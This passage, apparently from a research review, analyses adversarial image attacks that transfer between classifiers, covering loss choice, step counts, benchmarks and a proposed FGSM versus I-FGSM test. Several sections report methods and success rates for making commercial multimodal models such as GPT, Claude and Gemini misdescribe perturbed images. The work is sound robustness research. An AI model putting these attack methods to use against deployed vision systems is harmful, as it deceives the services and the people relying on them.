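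### Several source models and the Clarifai test

Liu and colleagues obtained much better targeted transfer by attacking four networks together and testing on a fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label on 38% to 46% of images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The ResNet results were probably helped by the fact that two of the four attacked networks were also ResNets.

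These perturbations were also larger, with a root-mean-square size of about 30 compared with 23 for the single-source attacks. Size alone probably does not explain the large gain, because larger perturbations had not improved targeted transfer from one source. The gain needed both several sources and many steps, since one-step attacks using all four sources achieved no better targeted transfer than attacks using a single source.

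The team then submitted perturbed images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. They computed 100 targeted images on VGG-16 and another 100 on four networks together. Clarifai's labels were unrelated to the true content for 57% of the VGG-16 images and 76% of the four-network images, and close to the target label for 2% and 18% respectively.

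Clarifai used different labels from ImageNet, so the researchers judged for themselves whether its answers matched the chosen labels. For a picture of rose hips with the chosen label "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai's answers included "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". A stricter judge might have counted fewer matches, but the difference between 2% and 18% is too large to be chance with 100 images per group. The result was early evidence that a chosen label could transfer to a commercial system, although most of the attacks failed to produce it.

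### Hundreds of steps

Later researchers often trained extra models for each chosen label, because simpler targeted attacks seemed too weak. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that most tests had stopped the simpler attacks too early, typically after 20 steps or fewer. They ran attacks for up to 300 steps on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16 and a step size of 2. All the attacks combined momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing. These are the rates at which other networks gave the chosen label when the source was a ResNet-50:

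| Target model and loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121, logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16, logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3, cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception v3, logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

Success rose with every increase in the number of steps. The gains after 100 steps probably came from better perturbation directions rather than larger perturbations. At 2 per step, a pixel can reach its limit in eight steps, so the average change should have levelled off long before step 100.

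Extra steps did not help every attack. With VGG-16 as the source, the cross-entropy attack's success rate stayed below 1% at every step count. Zhao and colleagues also found that random resizing alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference. Momentum can steady an attack's direction, but it can't correct one that suits only the source model.

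Stopping attacks early can also change which one looks best. With several related source models, a more elaborate loss called Po+Trip succeeded more often than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% vs. 51.6%) but less often after 100 (84.4% vs. 87.7%). Given enough steps, the simple logit attack was competitive with TTP, which trains an image generator for each chosen label. From a ResNet-50 to a DenseNet-121, TTP succeeded on 79.6% of images and the logit attack on 75.9%. With four ResNets as sources, the logit attack succeeded more often (99.4% vs. 92.9%).

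### Cross-entropy and the logit loss

Let z_j be a network's raw score, or logit, for class j, and let t be the chosen label. The network's probability for t is p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j). A targeted attack with cross-entropy lowers

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ exp(z_j),  with ∂L/∂z_t = −1 + p_t

This derivative is −0.99 when p_t is 0.01 but only −0.001 when p_t reaches 0.999, so the loss then provides almost no gradient for raising the chosen label's score. An attack usually reaches this point quickly on the source model, well before the perturbation is strong enough to transfer. The logit loss, L = −z_t, has a derivative of −1 whatever the probability, so its gradient for raising the score does not shrink. Zhao and colleagues gave this as the reason the logit attack continued to improve with more steps.

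The explanation is incomplete for attacks that use the gradient's sign. The full cross-entropy gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_t) · [∇ₓz_t − Σ w_j ∇ₓz_j],  w_j = p_j / (1 − p_t)

where the sum covers every class except t. The factor 1 − p_t shrinks, but multiplying every entry by the same positive number leaves the signs unchanged. Momentum's rescaling of each gradient removes the factor too, so the shrinkage makes no difference to the steps until p_t is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1.

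The expression in brackets affects the direction. With cross-entropy, as in the least-likely attack, part of each step lowers the logits of the classes to which the source model assigns the highest probability, and these may not be the chosen label's main competitors on another network. With the logit loss, the whole step goes toward raising the chosen label's logit, which may be a better use of a limited budget.

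Results for easy and hard labels fit this account. When the chosen label was already the source model's second most probable class, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images and the logit loss on 83.8%. In that case, much of the success comes from lowering the correct class's score. When the chosen label was the least probable class, cross-entropy succeeded on 25.1% and the logit loss on 52.8%. Zhao and colleagues also found that Carlini and Wagner's loss, which uses raw scores but rewards the chosen label's lead over the highest-scoring other class, did consistently worse than the plain logit loss. But that loss can stop rewarding a larger lead once it reaches a set margin, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of comparing the chosen label with other classes.

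The logit loss has no upper limit on its reward, so it can outweigh a bounded objective combined with it in the same attack. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) gives this as the reason that its own method, which adds a bounded objective, yields a smaller gain when used with the logit loss.

Cross-entropy attacks can also be improved. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) takes finished perturbations, fine-tunes them and averages over the fine-tuning. This raised the cross-entropy attack's targeted success rate from 11.3% to 50.3% when transferring from a DenseNet-121 to a VGG-16. The original perturbations evidently contained something useful that the first stage had not fully exploited.

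Zhao and colleagues also tested Google Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service, with 100 adversarial images computed on four source models over 300 steps. The service could return up to ten labels, and a targeted attack counted as a success if the chosen label appeared anywhere in the list. This happened for 18% of images with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy. The correct label disappeared from the list for 51% of images with either loss, so the logit loss improved targeted transfer without producing more errors overall.

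### Step counts on commercial multimodal models

More recent tests use multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. These models have no fixed list of classes, so researchers usually pick a second image as the target. The attack succeeds if the model describes the perturbed image as if it were the target image.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, computed perturbations with a budget of 16 on five openly available models. They tested the perturbed images on six commercial models, two versions each of Gemini, GPT and Claude. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each model's descriptions of the perturbed image and the target image and scored their similarity from 0 to 1, with a score of at least 0.5 counting as a success.

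The average success rate over 1,000 image pairs was 75.0%, ranging from 67.2% on GPT-5.4 to 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026 the team tested five newer models, and the average was 66.7%. The rates were 55.7% to 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The team varied the number of steps in a smaller test with 100 image pairs per model:

| Steps | Average success on six commercial models |
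|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5% |
| 300 | 85.5% |
| 400 | 82.5% |
| 500 | 84.5% |

The three-point fall between 300 and 400 steps could be sampling noise. Six models with 100 pairs each give 600 outcomes, so the averages correspond to 513 successes at 300 steps and 495 at 400. If all the outcomes were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the fall would be about 1.4 standard errors.

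The outcomes are probably not independent, because an image that misleads one model is more likely to mislead another. If the six models always agreed, the standard error would be about 5 points. Using the same image pairs at both step counts would reduce the noise, since easy and hard pairs would affect both averages alike. Counting how many individual outcomes changed would settle the question, but Jia and colleagues report only success rates.

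Success fell on all six models at 400 steps. This may not be stronger evidence than the drop in the average, because if all six received the same perturbed images, one unlucky set of perturbations could have lowered every rate at once. At 500 steps, success was higher than at 300 on two models, the same on one and lower on three. Steady overfitting to the source models should have produced a more consistent decline.

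The 300-step figure may also be too high. The same setting scored 85.5% on these 100 pairs but 75.0% on the full 1,000, a gap more than three times as large as the dip. The team had chosen the attack's other settings using results on 100 pairs, apparently the same ones, which could have favoured the 300-step version. The 16-point rise from 100 to 300 steps is much more certain, at about 2.8 standard errors even if the six models always agreed.

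Success depended on varying the image during the attack as well as on the number of steps, as in the earlier tests on classifiers. When Jia and colleagues removed random changes of brightness and colour, average success on the 100 pairs fell from 85.5% to 67.5%, about the same drop as from stopping at 100 steps.

### The number of source models

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested their own attack with different numbers of source models, again using 300 steps and a budget of 16. The sources were versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Sets of one or two sources gave average success rates of 60.0%, 70.3% and 74.9% on six commercial models, with the lowest rate from a single source. The average was 81.4% with three sources and 82.2% with four.

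The 0.8-point gain from adding a fourth source model is too small to interpret. The four-source results are all whole percentages, which suggests a test on about 100 images, while the three-source results match those from the main test on 1,000 images. The fourth model also had the same architecture as one of the first three but different training data, so it may have added little new.

The attack method made at least as much difference as the number of sources. Nie and colleagues report 46.2% for an earlier attack with three sources and 60.0% for their own attack with one. Their measurements also give some evidence that larger perturbations don't explain the new attack's advantage. At the same budget, an earlier method called MPCAttack changed pixel values more on average than the new attack (by about 10.6, against 9.4, if the published figures are averages on a 0-to-1 scale) but succeeded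 less often, at 69.7% against 81.4%. A larger budget did clearly help the new attack, whose average success rose from 47.7% with a budget of 8 to 67.3% with 12.

An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), used many more sources, attacking between 1 and 64 image classifiers together. This was a different group from the one that tested Clarifai. Targeted success on other classifiers rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of sources doubled, though this can't continue indefinitely because success can't exceed 100%. The pattern also did not hold equally well for every attack. With an ordinary momentum attack, the sources' gradients increasingly cancelled each other out as their number grew, leaving little direction to follow.

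The same group tested commercial models of that period, using 12 versions of CLIP as source models. At a budget of 16, GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned the chosen content for 99% of images when that content was a cat and 52% when it was a car. At a budget of 8, the rates were 58% and 22%. An average over a few labels can therefore depend heavily on which labels the researchers pick.

### What tests on closed systems cannot show

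Without knowing a closed system's architecture and training data, researchers can't tell how much it differs from the source models, so they don't know why an attack on it succeeded. The company may use an image encoder closely related to one of the source models, in which case a high success rate would reflect that relationship more than a general ability to transfer.

Failed attacks are just as ambiguous, because a service may resize, compress or filter an image before the model receives it. In tests by Jia and colleagues, JPEG compression reduced average attack success from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%. If a company's software did something similar, its model would appear more resistant than it is. The lower success on GPT-5.6 could therefore mean that the model resists perturbations better, processes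 images differently or has less in common with the source models.

Results from closed systems can also be hard to reproduce. Both 2026 studies tested MPCAttack on 1,000 image pairs, with 300 steps and a budget of 16. Jia and colleagues report success rates of 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and 62.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nie and colleagues report 43.5% on GPT-5.4 and 76.7% on Claude 4.6, apparently the same Sonnet model. The 14.6-point difference on Claude is about seven standard errors, too large to be explained by sampling noise. The two teams drew their target images separately, and the attack code, the service or the scoring may also have differed.

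Researchers also can't measure the target model's loss from its text answers, so these tests can't check for overfitting in the strict sense. A success rate can fall just because the scoring model gives a few descriptions 0.4 instead of 0.5. The step-count test on commercial models started at 100 steps. It shows that targeted attacks benefit from more steps than that, but not whether a single-step attack such as FGSM would cause more untargeted errors on the same systems.

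## Large benchmarks and what their settings hide

Each paper on transfer tends to choose its own images, networks and settings. Large benchmarks remove some of this variation by running dozens of attacks on the same images and networks. But they aim to rank new attacks, so they include FGSM and I-FGSM only as baselines, if at all, and settings that suit the newer attacks may not suit a comparison between these two.

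### The February 2026 benchmark

The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues covers more than a hundred attacks. Most of its untargeted tests use a ResNet-50 as the source. The targets include three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences: an adversarially trained network, a system that adds random noise, and three that try to remove the perturbation before classifying. The tests use 1,000 images, the usual perturbation budget of 16 and a step size of 1.6, with ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

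These are average success rates for four of the attacks. OPS is the attack with the highest average in the untargeted tests.

| | FGSM | I-FGSM | Momentum | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Three convolutional networks | 45.2% | 29.3% | 49.6% | 98.7% |
| Four transformers | 16.0% | 12.3% | 22.8% | 94.8% |
| Five defences | 28.9% | 24.6% | 31.5% | 82.0% |
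| Published average | 30.3% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 91.2% |
| Average without the source | 28.7% | 21.7% | 33.1% | 90.4% |

The published average includes the source network among its 13 models. I-FGSM fools the source almost every time and FGSM only half the time, which narrows FGSM's average lead to 2.6 points. Without the source, FGSM leads by 7 points.

OPS accumulates gradients from several randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image. It fooled every ordinary target model on more than 90% of images, but it needs many more gradient computations, and Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report that number. OPS was much weaker when it had to make the target predict a chosen label. Against VGG-16, it succeeded on 19.7% of images, compared with 80.5% for L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to combine.

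### Twenty-three attacks and eleven defences

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), another large evaluation, gave more attention to the settings. It tested 23 attacks against nine defences on ImageNet. The extended version, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023; journal version 2026), adds Google Cloud Vision and PubDef, a network trained on perturbations from 24 public models.

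The team used 5,000 images that four convolutional networks all classified correctly, and plotted each iterative attack's success against its number of steps. The success of the three momentum attacks levelled off within 10 steps and sometimes declined afterwards, while other kinds of attack needed more steps. The team therefore gave the momentum attacks 10 steps and the other iterative attacks 50.

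Zhao, Zhang and colleagues mainly conclude that transfer depends heavily on the combination of attack and defence. CDA, which trains an image generator to produce perturbations, succeeded on 3.9% of images against NRP, a network that purifies images, and on 62.0% against DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. PI, a momentum attack, showed the opposite pattern, succeeding on 93.3% against NRP and 20.4% against DiffPure. They attribute this to NRP having learned to remove broad, smooth patterns like those from a generator, whereas DiffPure is better at removing fine noise.

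Even the ranking of plain and momentum attacks can change between benchmarks. Adding momentum lowered success against the NRP purifier from 78.9% to 49.4% in this evaluation, but raised it from 42.3% to 58.5% in the 2026 benchmark. Both used a ResNet-50 source and a budget of 16, but they may have placed different classifiers behind the purifier.

The choice of classifier could also explain some very high success rates. The plain multi-step attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of images against three defences that alter the image, but on only 79.6% against an undefended DenseNet-121. This gap would make sense if the three defences were protecting the source ResNet-50. The results would then measure whether perturbations survive a change to the image, as in the experiment with printed photographs, rather than whether they transfer to another network.

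### Equal limits and unequal perturbations

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also measured how visible the perturbations were. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio or PSNR, depends only on root-mean-square size:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS)

Converting the published averages gives approximate sizes for attacks that all had a limit of 16:

| Attack | PSNR | RMS size | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on Inception v3 |
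|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-step | 28.1 | 10.0 | 79.6% | 43.6% |
| Random resizing | 28.0 | 10.2 | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| Activation attack | 26.6 | 11.9 | 61.8% | 43.5% |
| Momentum | 24.9 | 14.6 | 85.7% | 55.8% |
| CDA | 24.2 | 15.7 | 99.2% | 97.8% |

FGSM was not among the 23 attacks, but its perturbation size would be close to 16, about 60% larger than the plain multi-step attack's at the same limit. Random resizing again transferred better than momentum, even though its perturbation was smaller. The activation attack, which makes the network's activations for an image resemble those for another image, produced a larger perturbation than the plain attack but transferred no better.

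The momentum attack's perturbations were already close to the size limit at ten steps, so they probably did not grow or shrink much afterwards. Overfitting is therefore a more plausible explanation for the attack's decline after that point than it was for I-FGSM with shrinking steps.

How visible a perturbation is depends on its pattern as well as its size. Perturbations made with an adversarially trained source had a root-mean-square size of about 15, yet they preserved image structure better than the plain attack did, by a standard measure of similarity. Ten graduate students judged 3,000 pairs of images and rated those from generator-based attacks worst. A small network was also 60% accurate at identifying which of 24 attacks had produced an image, compared with about 4% by chance.

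### How settings can change the ranking

*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) already describes steps of 1.6 as standard practice. Comparing the two benchmarks suggests how much step size can matter. In the 2026 benchmark, momentum beat I-FGSM by 21 points on VGG-16 and by 20 on Inception v3. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where the plain attack is also I-FGSM in form, momentum led by only 5 points on VGG-19 (78.1% against 72.7%) and by 12 on Inception v3.

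The momentum attack took ten steps in both benchmarks, so a stronger plain attack probably explains part of the change. The benchmarks also used different images and possibly different network weights, which could affect the two attacks unequally. On the transformer ViT, momentum's lead was slightly larger in the second benchmark (10 points, against 7 in the first), so better settings for the plain attack may help less on a very different network.

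The step-size rule can have a large effect by itself. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) reports nearly double I-FGSM's success on unseen networks after changing only how the attack scales its steps. Comparing different numbers of steps at only one step size can also mislead. In a supplementary test, Wu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on several source models with a budget of 20. With steps of 5, a long attack transferred worse than a short one, but with large steps the long attack transferred better. The best step size was about 15.

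Some baselines also stop too soon because they end as soon as the source model misclassifies the input. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an I-FGSM baseline with this rule and a limit on the number of steps. If the misclassification rule ends the attack, the perturbation stops just past the source model's decision boundary and may not fool a target whose boundary is slightly further away. FGSM always takes its full step, so this rule would handicap only the multi-step attack.

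Attacks that run for the same number of steps can also use different amounts of computation, because many average gradients over several altered copies of the image in each step. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues transferred attacks from Inception v3 to ResNet-50, an attack that adds random noise succeeded on 68.6% of images with 20 copies, compared with 65.4% for random resizing with one copy. Random resizing reached 76.5% when it also used 20 copies.

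The choice of target networks also affects the gap between FGSM and I-FGSM. In the 2026 benchmark, the gap was 16 points on convolutional targets and less than 4 on transformers. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types and found that the attacks' ranking changed. It also reports that no adversarial example transferred to all the popular models, and concludes that testing mainly on convolutional networks overestimates transfer.

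Finally, benchmarks count success on different sets of images, and some, including the 2026 benchmark, don't exclude images that the target network misclassifies without any attack. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report clean accuracy, which shows how misleading this can be. Their plain multi-step attack had a "success rate" of 22.1% against an adversarially trained network that already misclassified 22.2% of the clean images, so the attack caused no net increase in errors. All but one of the other attacks scored within four percentage points of that clean error rate, and the exception used an adversarially trained source network.

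### Whether a budget of 16 overstates transfer

Wang, Zheng and colleagues criticise the usual test more broadly in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026). They argue that a high untargeted success rate with a budget of 16 may not mean that two models share a weakness, because the perturbation may simply damage the image enough to confuse many models. They wanted to rule out this explanation before turning to their main question, whether defences of the same kind share weaknesses.

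They used 500 images that all the models under comparison classified correctly. PGD took ten steps, each a quarter of the budget. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, these are average success rates on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B:

| Attack | Any wrong label, budget 16 | Any wrong label, budget 4 | Chosen label, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
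| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| MEF, which seeks flat regions of the loss | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

OPS still fooled the source model on 96.4% of images at the smaller budget, so the attack hadn't failed. The ranking also depended on the source model. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues switched from the ordinary ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained Swin-B, plain PGD with a budget of 16 fooled the same three targets on an average of 78.3% of images, a higher rate than OPS had achieved from the ResNet-50.

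The results show that a single success rate at a budget of 16 is a poor guide to transfer in general. They are weaker evidence that damage to the image caused the high rates, because a perturbation that exploits a weakness shared by both models should also succeed less often when it is four times smaller. PGD's 6.2% also shows that not every perturbation within a limit of 16 confuses these targets, although PGD's perturbations may have been smaller on average than those of OPS. Random perturbations of the same size and similar coarseness would give a better estimate of how much error comes from damage alone.

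The smaller budget also reduces success more when the source is robust. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, halving the budget from 16 to 8 reduced the plain attack's success on DenseNet-121 from 79.6% to 53.9%. With a source trained to resist changes of up to 8, success fell from 77.7% to 22.7%. This supports the idea that different budgets partly explain the conflicting results on robust sources.

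PGD's low success rate also suggests that better step settings can improve transfer only to a limited extent. Even with steps of 4, more than twice the usual length, PGD rarely transferred from the ResNet-50 to these newer designs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did not include FGSM in this comparison, so it is unclear whether a single step would have done better.

### A fair test of one step against many

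A fair test would start with several thousand images that every network classifies correctly. It would measure transfer between networks with the same design but different starting weights, as in the original 2016 experiment, and also to related designs, unrelated designs and defended networks. It would report each group's results separately and leave the source network out of the average.

Both attacks should raise the same loss for the correct class, without momentum, resizing or smoothing. FGSM takes one step of the full budget. I-FGSM should run for up to 300 steps, without stopping when it fools the source, at several step sizes, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for a budget of 16. Separate runs that follow the usual rule of dividing the budget by the number of steps (α = ε/T) would show how much that rule affects the results. The whole comparison should also be run with budgets of 4 and 8,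 because Guo and colleagues found that which attack did better could depend on the budget.

In their review, Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as ordinary files before testing them. This matters more for I-FGSM because steps of 1.6 usually produce fractional pixel values, which are rounded on saving, whereas a single step of 16 from a whole number needs no rounding.

Researchers then need to compare the attacks in two ways, first with the same per-pixel limit, which is the usual test, and then with the same root-mean-square size. For example, they would compare an I-FGSM perturbation that has a root-mean-square size of 10 with an FGSM perturbation at ε = 10. This gives FGSM a lower maximum change, so it is worth adding a version without the sign operation. In that version, researchers rescale the final single-step and multi-step perturbations to the same L2 length and drop the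 per-pixel limit, because rescaling could break it.

Comparisons of single-step and multi-step attacks should also control for the number of gradients. A 20-step attack uses 20 gradients, and its advantage could come from averaging out noise rather than from following the loss as the image changes. To test this, a single-step attack could average 20 gradients from slightly noisy copies of the clean image, then take one full step. If it transferred as well as 20-step I-FGSM, the number of gradients would matter more than the path I-FGSM takes.

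For each step size, the report should plot the source's loss, the target's loss and the perturbation's size after every step. The two loss curves would show any overfitting in the strict sense, but if the perturbation shrank at the same time, its smaller size could be the cause. A second graph should plot target error against perturbation size for both attacks, with random noise of the same size as a control. Researchers should choose the best I-FGSM settings on separate images and pairs of networks, so that the test results aren't biased towards settings that did well by chance.

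Besides the two attacks' error rates, the results should include the number of images on which only FGSM, only I-FGSM, both or neither fooled the target. These counts make the comparison more precise. If exactly one attack fooled the target on 1,000 of 5,000 images, the difference between the success rates would have a standard error of about √1,000 / 5,000, or 0.6 percentage points. A second table, limited to images on which both attacks fooled the source, would avoid the unequal denominators in the 2016 transfer rates. Top-5 errors would show whether either attack produces more severe mistakes. The standard error covers only the choice of images, so researchers would also have to retrain each design several times and repeat the test to learn how much the result varies between networks.
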